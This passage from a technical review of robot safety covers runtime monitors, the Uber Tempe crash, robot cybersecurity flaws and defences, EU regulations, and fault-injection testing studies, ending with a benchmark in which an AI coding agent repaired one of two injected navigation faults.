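In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a monitor for the AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled robot, to show how such a robot might inspect nuclear sites. Ordinary ROS navigation software drives the robot, while the monitor, a separate program, enforces a single rule: the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. An override node passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero once the monitor requests a stop.

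The researchers verified the two parts separately. They used a model checker to show that whenever the monitor registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". They then modelled the override node in Dafny and proved that it outputs only zero speeds after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

The model checker can't express deadlines, so "eventually" in these proofs sets no time limit. The program itself records "stopped" immediately after ordering the stop, so the entry doesn't confirm that the wheels have stopped. In the published excerpt, the surroundings simulated for the model checker randomly generate "stopped" but never "too close". If the full version does the same, the property holds trivially because its condition never arises.

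The override node keeps passing on speed commands if the monitor crashes or loses its connection before requesting a stop. In the Dafny model, the node sends a zero speed only when the next navigation command arrives, so if the navigation software has frozen, a stop request sends nothing to the wheels. A robot that keeps carrying out its last speed command would then drive on. Letting the wheels move only while they receive a "clear to move" signal would fix both problems.

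The 5 cm limit leaves little room for braking. With the invented robot's brakes and a delay of 140 ms, a robot could stop within 5 cm only if it were travelling at about 0.25 m/s or slower, even if the obstacle stood still. The published code also compares the lidar's shortest reading directly with 5 cm. Unless another part of the program corrects for the sensor's position, the code measures the 5 cm from the lidar, not the robot's edge.

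In a simulated nuclear store, the monitor stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation settings, and it still intervened several times after that. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They don't report the number of trials or how far from the obstacles the robot stopped, so the tests don't give a coverage figure.

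Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor and the navigation software share a computer, a lidar and some ROS packages, so a single event could disable both. They intend to separate the two in a final version. They also lack compositional guarantees, which are proofs of how the safety of the whole follows from its parts, and they say this limits what they can claim about overall safety. A simple hardware cut-off could enforce the present rule, but they use a program because it could later do more, such as guide the robot back to a door.

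### Rejecting unsafe commands at the lower level

Another approach is to build the rules into the software that carries out commands. In *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013) did this for Dala, a rover they tested in a Mars exploration scenario. A tool translated descriptions of the rover's modules into a formal model, to which the researchers added rules such as not driving while the high-resolution camera takes a picture and stopping if the speed reference is too old. An engine then ran the model on the rover and at each step allowed only actions the rules permitted.

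An earlier system from the same laboratory filtered requests from outside and kept its own record of the robot's state, which could differ from the actual state. The generated controller has only one record. When the researchers injected faults, it prevented the unsafe situations and reported them to the planning software, which took corrective action. This demonstration did not measure coverage. "Correct by construction" applies only to the rules somebody wrote, and the method doesn't verify the ordinary code inside each module.

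The rover's modules used about ten times as much processor time with the generated controller, 279 seconds instead of 27, although the mission took only about four seconds longer. This comparison didn't include the safety rules, so it doesn't measure the overhead of enforcing them.

One of the rules, which stopped the navigation module from reading map data that was too old, could have frozen the rover. In a rare sequence of events, navigation waited for fresh data, a shared clock waited for navigation, and the mapping module couldn't produce new data until the clock advanced. A verification tool found this deadlock. The first repair, which aborted the drive command when the data was old, led to another deadlock if the command was already ending. The second repair covered that case. Safety rules therefore need the same checks for unwanted interactions as the software they restrict.

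A team still has to decide which rules to enforce. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) write the rules during the hazard analysis, use them to check that the design contains the required protections, and have a separate safety system enforce them while the robot runs. They report that this system consistently identified and handled faults they injected into the controller of a simulated mobile robot.

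A robot also needs a fallback when the monitor rejects a command. *Enhancing Resilience in Robotic Systems through Self-Awareness and Adaptive Recovery* (Wu, Morozov and Kahl, 2025) groups components into chains that each provide one service. A program at the end of each chain checks the result before passing it on. If the result is poor, the robot can return to an earlier step, use a spare component or switch to another chain. The check adds up weighted scores, which is risky for safety limits. If accuracy and speed each count for 0.4, collision avoidance for 0.2 and the pass mark is 0.8, a path with full marks for accuracy and speed passes even if it fails the collision check. Safety limits should therefore be separate conditions that every result must meet.

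Learned policies, the models that control movement directly, are harder to supervise with such rules because they may never issue a named request, such as "take a picture", that a controller could reject. A monitor can still check speed, force and distance, regardless of how the policy reached its decision. Some newer monitors are themselves learned and raise an alarm when the policy's behavior differs from that in successful runs. They may detect that a gripper keeps missing a cup, which no distance limit would reveal. But their test data limits their coverage, and an unfamiliar scene may cause both the policy and the monitor to fail.

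### False stops and disabled safeguards

False alarms add up quickly when a monitor checks often. If it makes ten checks a second and one in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the robot stops about 29 times in an eight-hour shift, roughly as often as the robot with a dusty scanner window. A dangerous command comes only once in 125 shifts, so workers would see about 3,600 false stops for every necessary one. They may well try to bypass the monitor. If they bypass it for 1% of the working time, its coverage falls to 99% at best.

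Concern about false alarms also shaped the design of the Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that when the system detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system warned the operator and slowed the car gradually, without braking as hard as it was allowed to.

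Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise in time that she was crossing in front of the car. According to Smart Cities Dive, it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay took up one second of that, leaving 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 44 mph travels about 4 m.

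Removing the delay would not have stopped the car in time. It was travelling at 44 mph and was about 24 m from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph at the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would have reduced that speed to about 17 mph.

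Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but according to the NTSB's final report, it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

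Volvo's automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving, Uber's system relied on the operator in an emergency, and the operator presumably relied on the system. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A review of each safeguard by itself could easily miss these dependencies, so a team should record how each one depends on the others and test what happens when one is absent. After the crash, Uber changed its system so that it would also brake to reduce the force of a collision it couldn't avoid.

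### Robots that cannot simply stop

The monitors described so far mostly end in a stop, which works for a wheeled robot on a level floor. Benjumea and colleagues warn that even there, stopping isn't safe if the robot comes to rest near a hazard, such as a source of radiation. For some machines, cutting the power creates the danger. A drone that loses power at a height of 10 m hits the ground at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. Its safe state is on the ground, and it needs working motors and sensors to land.

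Many walking robots have the same problem while standing still, because they stay upright only by constantly correcting their balance. If a robot 1.7 m tall loses power, it can fall on anyone within about 1.7 m of its feet. If it tips over like a uniform rod, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. A protective stop that cuts the power when someone comes within 1.5 m could therefore make the robot fall on that person.

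Sha and colleagues designed Simplex with a separate safety controller for equipment that isn't safe when it fails. One demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. Audience members could insert any bug into the application software, and the researchers report that control never became worse. Keeping a walking robot upright while it carries a load among people is much harder for a simple controller.

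A walking robot could kneel or sit down before switching off, but this requires its leg motors, balance sensors, computer and battery. These parts then belong to the safety function, so the failure-rate sum has to include them and the reliable core is no longer small. A fault in one of the leg motors needed for sitting down may also have caused the emergency. ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. In the meantime, a builder has to define a safe state for each situation and either keep people outside the area where the robot could fall or have it sit down before anyone comes near.

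## Limiting what an intruder in one component can reach

A monitor that catches 99.99% of dangerous commands protects people well against programs that go wrong by chance, but much less well against an intruder, who can choose both the command and when to send it.

### Why an attack changes the calculation

Earlier, the invented robot's general route issued a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, so a monitor with 99.99% coverage missed one every 10 million hours. If an intruder controls the planner, they can issue a dangerous command each time the robot meets someone, which happens about 20 times an hour. If coverage stays at 99.99%, one command gets through every 500 hours. But coverage is an average over situations that arise by chance, and the intruder can wait until the robot carries the 1.6 m pipe, when the protective stop always comes too late for someone in front of it.

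An intruder can also defeat redundancy. Two cheap scanners are safer than one good scanner because they rarely fail together. But if both accept the same factory password, anyone who knows it can disable both within a minute, so the attack is a common-cause failure. A manufacturer with a thousand robots expects about one a year to lose its protective stop through random faults, but an intruder who finds a weakness they all share could disable the stop on all of them in a day. Nobody can reliably estimate a failure rate for such attacks, because it depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out.

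The weakest component limits the robot's security when an intruder can choose between several ways in. If a tablet, a maintenance port and a Bluetooth link all lead to the safety controller, an intruder will use the least protected one. But if the intruder has to pass the tablet's login, a firewall and a lock on the safety controller in turn, the robot is at least as hard to attack as the strongest barrier. This holds only if the barriers are different, because an intruder who learns a password shared by all three can pass them all.

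### What a compromised operator's app could reach

Suppose an intruder takes over the tablet that runs the operator's app. The table compares an open onboard network, where any device can send anything to any other, with a divided one, where the tablet can exchange only video and the operator's requests with the main computer.

| Target | Open network | Divided network |
|---|---|---|
| Video and operator's requests | Within reach | Within reach |
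| List of people for the planner | The intruder can send a false list | The main computer rejects it |
| Drive commands | The intruder can send them directly | The drives accept them only from the motion controller |
| Network capacity | The intruder can delay stop orders | A limit on the tablet's traffic prevents this |
| "Clear to move" messages | The intruder can imitate the safety controller | The tablet can't reach the drives |
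| Safety controller's program | The intruder can change it unless it has its own lock | The tablet can't reach the controller |

An intruder who compromises one tablet on the open network can therefore defeat both routes. On the divided network, the same intruder can watch the video and send the robot to the wrong bench, but the planner still steers around people and the scanner still stops the robot.

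The division is weakest at the app's server program, which must accept messages from the tablet and shares the main computer with the rest of the general route. An intruder who gets from the tablet into that program and then into the operating system controls the detector, planner and motion controller. The protective route must then work without relying on anything from the main computer, including the settings file that the safety controller shares with the planner.

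### Authenticated messages in ROS 2

A ROS 2 subscriber normally accepts messages from any node on the right topic, so an intruder's program can impersonate the camera driver. The original ROS has the same weakness. In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) attacked a model industrial installation built on the original ROS. All four groups of attacks compromised the network of nodes, and three of them took control of most but not all of the robot endpoints.

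ROS 2 has security features to prevent this, but they are off by default. When a team turns them on, each process needs a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the topics it may publish or read. The middleware rejects processes without a valid certificate, enforces the lists and can encrypt messages. On the invented robot, the team would allow the app's server program only to read video and publish the operator's requests. If the program tried to publish a list of people, the planner would never receive it.

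These permissions apply to a whole process rather than to each node in it. If the team runs the server program and the planner in one process to save memory, the server program gains the planner's permissions.

Authentication also can't show that a message is true. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a physical robot arm with these features on and found that receivers still accepted false messages from a compromised component as genuine. A false "nobody near" message from a compromised detector is as dangerous signed as unsigned, so the scanner remains necessary.

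### What the protection costs in delay

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a thesis, measured the average delay of a million ROS 2 messages. With DDS Security, the standard behind these features, the delay was 1.55 times as long as without protection. With a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two points, it was 3.06 times as long. With both, it was 4.19 times as long.

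Suppose the invented robot's scanner reading and stop order each take 2 ms to cross the network. DDS Security would add about 2.2 ms to the two messages combined, and the gap to an approaching person would close by 6 mm in that time. With a VPN as well, the two messages would take about 17 ms, half of the 33 ms available. These figures are averages, so the team still has to determine the longest delay.

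The increase was smaller in *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026), which used desktop computers to simulate a hospital ward. Over Wi-Fi, average delays rose from 1.9–3.5 ms to 2.1–4.0 ms, depending on message size. Much of the delay from encryption is a fixed amount per message, so it matters more on a fast cable than on a slow radio link.

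Delay is therefore a poor reason to leave the general route unprotected. A VPN makes sense for remote maintenance but adds little between components inside the robot. The scanner and drives may be too simple to run DDS. They can instead use a message authentication code, which works like a checksum but requires a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't calculate a valid code.

### Zones and crossings

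IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, divides a system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of components with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled crossing between zones. Part 3-2 requires designers to separate safety-related equipment from everything else, physically or logically, or else treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices and devices connected temporarily, such as a technician's laptop.

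The standard defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled intruders with extensive resources and strong motivation. Unlike performance levels, security levels don't correspond to a failure frequency, so the team can't add them to the sum for the protective route.

The invented robot needs at least three zones: the tablet, the general route, and the protective route. A firewall between the tablet and the general route lets through only video and a short list of requests. The protective zone can send status reports to the main computer but needs nothing from it. The drives are harder to isolate because they belong to both routes. They have to accept speed commands from the main computer, so the team must ensure that nobody can use the same connection to change the drives' software or switch off their response to a stop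 order.

*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes an attack on a transport robot without such zones. Its protective route was much like the invented robot's, with laser scanners connected to a safety controller that cut power to the motors when an object came too close. Researchers got into the robot's own Wi-Fi, which had a default password, and from there could reach every device on board. They changed the safety controller's program so that the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. Nothing separated the Wi-Fi from the protective route, and the safety controller had no effective lock. The manufacturer acknowledged and fixed the weakness.

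*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* describes what appears to be the same weakness in the MiR-100, a mobile robot whose main computer and safety controller were both connected to a wireless access point. An intruder could use this weakness to disable the robot's main safety function. The researchers protected the safety controller by putting an ordinary, inexpensive commercial firewall between it and the main computer, without changing the robot's software.

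### A stop that networked software can't override

The most dependable barrier is a circuit that carries no messages. An emergency-stop button can cut power to the motors directly and let spring-loaded brakes engage. No program can then keep the motors running, even if an intruder controls it. Many safety scanners also have an output that does the same when something enters their zone, so the invented robot's stop order could travel on its own pair of wires.

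The wires protect the signal but not the program that generates it. On the transport robot, the safety controller cut the power, so a better cable to the motors would not have helped once somebody had changed the controller's program. The team should therefore require physical access, such as a key switch inside the housing, to change the safety controller's program or the scanner's zones. Technicians would have to walk to the robot for every adjustment, which is inconvenient, but an intruder could not change these settings over the network.

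Signed updates protect the software that can't be locked away like this. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot installs only updates with a valid signature. It should also refuse old versions, or an intruder could reinstall one with a known weakness. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* lists a flaw in robots from Universal Robots, which installed add-on programs without checking their integrity. However, signed software can still have faults. The update behind the wrong altitude reading on Amazon's MK30 drone came from the drone's own maker, so it would have passed a signature check.

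### When security measures get in the way of safety

Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the tablet locks for 15 minutes after five attempts, an operator who keeps mistyping the password in work gloves can't cancel a dangerous movement. Under IEC 62443-3-3, accounts needed for essential functions, which include safety functions, must not lock, even temporarily. The standard also requires safety functions to keep working during an attack that overloads the network.

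A sensible rule for the invented robot is that anyone can stop it, but only an authorised person can restart it. A prankster could then interrupt the work repeatedly without hurting anyone. The rule is unsafe for a drone, because anyone could stop its motors and make it fall on people below. Even on the wheeled robot, a stop can leave somebody pinned by the arm, so the arm also needs a manual release that works without a login.

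Authentication can cause stops. If the safety controller's certificate expires, the drives will reject its "clear to move" messages and brake. If the robot is safe when stationary, the team should accept this and renew certificates well in advance. A walking robot has to start a controlled sit-down instead.

A security engineer wants to install a correction the same day, while a safety engineer wants to repeat the tests on the changed software first. The team can update the app the same day, but it may have to leave a known weakness in the safety controller for weeks while the tests continue. The firewall and key switch help most during this time because they keep an intruder from reaching the weakness.

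### Weaknesses that researchers found in commercial robots

In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues published an experimental study of the security of an industrial robot controller. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, reports that they found backdoors in its firmware and ways around its authentication. The controller had no effective limit on who could give it orders. He concludes that hands-on examination finds flaws that abstract modelling would not predict. This also applies to the map of a robot's components, because the map can record that a component requires authentication, but testing is needed to find out whether an intruder can bypass it.

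The September 2025 disclosure concerned the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Owners need the robot's Bluetooth connection once, on the first day, to set up its Wi-Fi. Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found that anyone within Bluetooth range could use this connection to gain full control of the robot's software. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the encryption keys built into the robots' software had become public, and the robots didn't check the setup data they received. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry *CVE-2025-35027* attributes the flaw's presence in several models to their common firmware.

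The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others in range without human help, although their published demonstration only restarted a robot. The security group AHA!'s advisory, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), rates one of the flaws at 7.3 out of 10. According to the advisory, this rating assumes an intruder who has already passed the login, but a related flaw made the login trivial to bypass. A team can underestimate security flaws, like component failures, by ranking them one at a time.

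The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to the advisory, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. Makris and Finisterre told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped responding that month. They published their findings on 20 September. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw it described.

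Unitree reacted faster the following year. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) summarises further weaknesses in the G1 that Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. One attack combined weaknesses in the robot's Bluetooth connection, its firmware and Unitree's cloud service. It reached the computer that controls the robot's walking, according to *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). The cloud service had not checked whether the person asking for a robot's key owned that robot. Unitree added the check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. This check closed the route to other people's robots, even though The Hacker News could not confirm a firmware release that fixed the remaining flaws.

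Laflamme lists disabling collision detection among the things an intruder could do to the robot, which weighs about 40 kg. An independent stop circuit would protect against this, but the wheeled robot's circuit can't simply be reused on a humanoid, which may fall when it loses power. Laflamme tested whether an intrusion could spread between robots on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse.

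All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, not attacks that injured someone. Mayoral-Vilches quotes a survey that found no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid robot, but this is limited reassurance because few humanoids were in use at the time. The cases don't show that Unitree's robots are less secure than others. Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on them because they are available and affordable.

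### What ISO 10218 and EU law require

ISO 10218 and two EU regulations require builders to deal with tampering, from different dates.

| Rule | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published in February 2025 | Consider cybersecurity to the extent that it affects the robot's safety |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Protect safety functions against accidental and deliberate corruption |
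| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Design products securely, correct vulnerabilities and report attacks |

ISO 10218 requires the builder to consider in the risk assessment whether an intruder could defeat a safety function. IEC 62443 covers the technical measures, such as zones and access control.

Under Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The invented robot on its open network would have trouble meeting this requirement, because a compromised tablet could disable the protective stop. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of changes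 to it, whether legitimate or not. It must also keep a log of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with a data connection sold in the EU, including robots. Manufacturers will have to deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for at least five years unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. Where technically feasible, they will have to supply security updates separately from new features. Separate updates reduce the conflict over retesting, because a small correction to the safety controller affects fewer earlier tests than a new version.

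The reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before December 2027. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger these deadlines unless someone is using the flaw in real attacks. For weaknesses like those in the Unitree robots, the duty to correct vulnerabilities without delay is more important, but it applies only from December 2027.

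## Testing the assembled robot with injected faults

Most of the protections proposed for the invented robot guard against faults that may not occur for years. To test them without waiting, engineers inject these faults and watch the whole robot, checking whether the network switch holds back the tablet's traffic and whether the drives brake when messages stop.

### How to inject a fault

The team uses the component map to choose where to inject faults, because a fault could travel along any arrow or shared resource on it. They start with the components they ranked as most critical. They inject faults at interfaces, where one component passes something to another, because the receiving component reacts to what arrives, not to the defect that caused it. Five kinds of fault cover most of the ways a faulty component can affect others.

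| Fault | What the tester does | Example on the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Discards messages | The planner gets no list of people for a second |
| Delay | Holds messages back | Scanner readings arrive 100 ms late |
| Corrupt | Changes a value inside a valid message | Every distance to a person is 0.4 m too long |
| Crash | Kills a program or cuts its power | The motion controller dies at full speed |
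| Overload | Uses up something that components share | The tablet requests as much video as it can |

In ROS 2, a tester can rename a topic so that its messages pass through an extra node, which drops, delays or changes them. The protective route doesn't use ROS, so the tester needs a device wired into the cable to inject faults there.

The team first runs the robot undisturbed, then with the injector connected but inactive, and finally with the fault. Even when inactive, the injector is an extra node that takes processor time and delays messages slightly. Without the second set of runs, the team could mistake this disturbance for an effect of the fault.

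In every run, the team measures harm and task performance. The measures of harm include the smallest distance to a person, the speed and force of any contact, and whether the gripper kept hold of its load. The task measures are whether the part arrived and how long it took. Both are needed because a robot could pass every distance test by never moving, or deliver every part while passing too close to people. An overhead camera is more reliable than the robot's own log, which the fault may have affected.

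### Simulation, hardware in the loop and physical trials

In a simulation, the robot and its surroundings are both software, so the team can run thousands of tests, including ones that would wreck a real robot. But the simulated brakes behave as they were programmed to, which may differ from how the real brakes behave.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the robot's real computers to a simulated world. It shows real delays and competition for memory, but not the effects of worn brakes or a slippery floor. Physical trials include all of these, but they are slow and require dummies in place of people and an independent way to stop the robot.

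A sensible order is to search for failures in simulation, then measure timing with the real computers, and then confirm the most dangerous cases on the robot. The team should also run the same few dozen tests in simulation and on the robot. If the stopping distances differ by more than the measurement error, the team has to correct the simulation before relying on thousands of simulated runs.

### Three tests for the invented robot

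Suppose the team has lowered the robot's top speed to 0.8 m/s and installed a switch that limits the tablet's traffic. The drives now brake if they receive no valid speed command or no valid "clear to move" message for 30 ms.

| Test | Fault and situation | The robot passes if, in each of 300 runs, |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The tablet floods the network while the robot and a dummy approach each other at 0.8 and 1.6 m/s | it stands still before the gap falls below 0.25 m |
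| Crash | The tester kills the motion controller just after a full-speed command, with a part in the gripper | it stops within 0.22 m and keeps hold of the part |
| Missed person | An extra node deletes everyone from the detector's list while a dummy stands in the robot's path | it stops with at least 1.2 m between the dummy and the nearest point of the robot or its load |

In the overload test, the robot needs 1.14 m of its 1.5 m zone to stop, which leaves 364 mm. The criterion reserves 250 mm of that for swinging hands and measuring errors, so messages may take at most 47 ms to cross the network. The testers should vary when each run starts so that the dummy enters the zone at different points in the scanner's sweep.

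The crash test repeats the situation in which Navigation2's control module crashed and the robot drove on. The drives wait 30 ms for a command and need another 20 ms to start braking. The robot covers 40 mm in that time and 160 mm while braking. With 20 mm added for measurement error, the criterion is a stopping distance of 220 mm.

In the missed-person test, the scanner has to stop the robot without help from the detector. The robot travels 272 mm after the dummy's legs enter the zone, so it should stop about 1.23 m from the dummy. With the 1.6 m pipe in its gripper, the robot fails the test even though every component on the protective route works correctly.

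### MAVFI and the weakest module of a drone

In an early test of this kind, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021, *MAVFI*) injected single-bit faults into the ROS software of a simulated drone that had to fly to a goal among obstacles. Radiation or electrical noise can flip a bit in a processor, and the program then continues with a wrong result and no warning. The researchers ran 100 flights for each module, flipping one bit in it once per flight, and another 100 flights without a fault.

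The drone's perception software turned camera data into points in space, entered the points in a map of occupied cells, and checked for collisions. A planner then chose a path and a controller followed it. Faults in the first two perception modules had little or no effect. If a fault marks one occupied cell as free, the neighbouring cells are still marked as occupied, so the drone still avoids the obstacle. Faults in the collision check had more effect, because a wrong result can cause needless replanning or a crash.

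Faults in planning and control had the largest effects, lengthening flights by up to 57.3% and cutting the success rate by up to 8%. Testing the map module and the planner separately would have revealed a wrong cell and a misplaced waypoint, but only complete flights showed that the planner's error mattered more. The ranking is rough because, with 100 flights per module, eight extra failures are only about twice the statistical error.

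Hsiao and colleagues also built two detectors that monitor how much the values passed between modules change from one moment to the next. One raises an alarm if a single value changes far more than usual, and the affected stage then repeats its calculation. The other uses an autoencoder, a small neural network that has learned how the values normally change together. When it raises an alarm, only the control stage repeats its calculation. The table gives the share of successful flights in four simulated environments. Each entry is based on 300 flights, except those in the fault-free column, which are based on 100.

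| Environment | No fault | Fault | Fault and range detector | Fault and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 83% | 84.7% |

In the best environment for each, the range detector recovered 89.6% of the lost flights and the autoencoder recovered 100%. In the worst environment for each, they recovered about three quarters and 92%. Recovery can also be slow, since repeating a map update took 289 ms. In that time, the invented robot at its original full speed and a person walking towards it would come 0.75 m closer together. This remedy therefore suits the general route but not the protective stop.

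The choice of computer also affected flight time, which was 322 s on a small ARM board and 115 s on a desktop processor. The researchers used real computers but no real drone.

They left out faults in memory and caches, which error-correcting codes usually protect, and faults in the processor's control logic. They also left out crashed nodes, reasoning that ROS detects and restarts them. This is a large omission because the robot may still be carrying out its last command while a node is down.

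Memory faults need a different approach because there are so many bits to test. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, studied chips that plan a robot's movements. Each chip stores the space the robot sweeps through in each possible movement. A flipped bit can change that stored space, and the chip may then treat a blocked movement as free.

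Testing every bit by injecting faults can take 24,000 hours of processor time. Shah and colleagues instead calculated how much of the surface of the space the robot sweeps through would be left exposed to obstacles by each flipped bit, and used this to choose which faults to inject. They needed 23,000 times fewer injections and lost little accuracy. When they protected the bits with the largest exposed surface, the failure rate was on average 12.3 times lower than when they spread the same amount of protection evenly. A team testing a whole robot can similarly estimate how much harm each fault could expose people to, then use the estimates to choose which faults to inject.

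### Perception errors in a simulated car

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) found that perception faults can be harmful, although the drone results might suggest otherwise. They injected errors between a simulated car's perception and its control. The car had to cross a street on which five other vehicles had the right of way. They compared 8,695 ordinary runs with 9,661 runs in which the injector was on.

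The table shows how each error changed the odds of a collision (the ratio of runs with a collision to runs without one). In ordinary runs, the odds were about 0.01.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 times |
| The car can't perceive part of the scene | 4.92 times |
| Positions are rotated | 2.52 times |
| The car perceives a vehicle that isn't there | 2.23 times |
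| Information arrives late | 1.81 times |
| Distances are wrong | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) |
| All errors together | 3.09 times |

The drone lost only one cell of its map, and the neighbouring cells compensated, but the car lost track of another vehicle, sometimes for the entire run, with nothing to compensate. How critical a component is therefore depends on the type of fault, and a team that injects only the mildest kind may rank its components wrongly.

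The effect of a fault also depended on its size, its direction and the vehicle it concerned. A delay of about 0.29 s had no significant effect on collisions, but one of about 0.58 s tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, whereas rotations to the left had no significant effect. When the error concerned the third crossing vehicle, the odds fell to about a quarter. These differences probably come from the layout of this one crossing, so a fault that seems harmless in one scenario needs testing in others.

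Nascimento and colleagues also report that the average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 m to 7.02 m when the injector was on. The injected errors can't explain all of this drop. For errors meant to last a whole run, the program determined only once, at the start, whether to inject anything. At the chosen probabilities, only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error, yet the average distance in that group fell by 1.73 m. If the other 82% resembled ordinary runs, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 m, which is more than the original 8.62 m.

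Something else must have differed between the two groups, and the researchers could have measured its effect by including runs with an inactive injector. The collision results are more credible because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability of an error. But these results come from a simplified controller and a stand-in for real perception software, and the researchers did not check them on a vehicle.

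### What a failing arm does to its surroundings

Distance to the robot's base is a poor measure of the danger from a dropped load. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) accept that some failures are inevitable and ask what the robot then hits, spills or drops. Their simulation framework, FailBench, changes motor strength, joint behaviour and sensor readings while a simulated robot works. They list 19 types of failure in the actuators, sensors, gripper and power supply, and name five that the injector supports so far: a dead joint, a loose joint, a noisy sensor, a drifting sensor and a failed gripper.

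For each position along a path, they calculate the expected harm as

probability of hitting an object × severity of the hit,

added up over all the objects nearby. Their experiment covers only dropped loads. A simulated arm carried an object across a table along four paths, with 60 runs per path and a 25% chance of a drop in each run, so about 15 drops per path.

| Path | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
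|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The observed harm agreed with the predictions on only two of the four paths, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the two generally agree. On the other two paths, the harm was about 10 and 13 times as high as predicted, and path 1 was predicted to be safer than path 3 but was much worse. The calculation counts only what lies below the load, but a moving arm may throw the load when it lets go. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because there were so few drops.

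The prediction is still useful for choosing paths to test, but it can't replace the tests. On the invented robot, hard braking could itself shake a part loose, so the crash test requires the gripper to keep hold of the part. The team should apply the same condition to every emergency stop.

### Faults that only show together

A robot can pass all its tests and still contain a dangerous fault. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) injected known faults into a simulated robot's navigation software and asked AI coding agents to repair it. A repair counted as successful if the robot passed hidden checks, including 21 simulated missions.

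In one example, the robot steered back towards its route ten times too weakly, and its code was missing a line that limited the speed command. The weak steering alone made six of the 21 missions fail, and both faults together made 16 fail. The missing line caused no failures by itself, because a robot that steers properly turns quickly enough without it. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the steering and passed every check, but it didn't restore the missing line.

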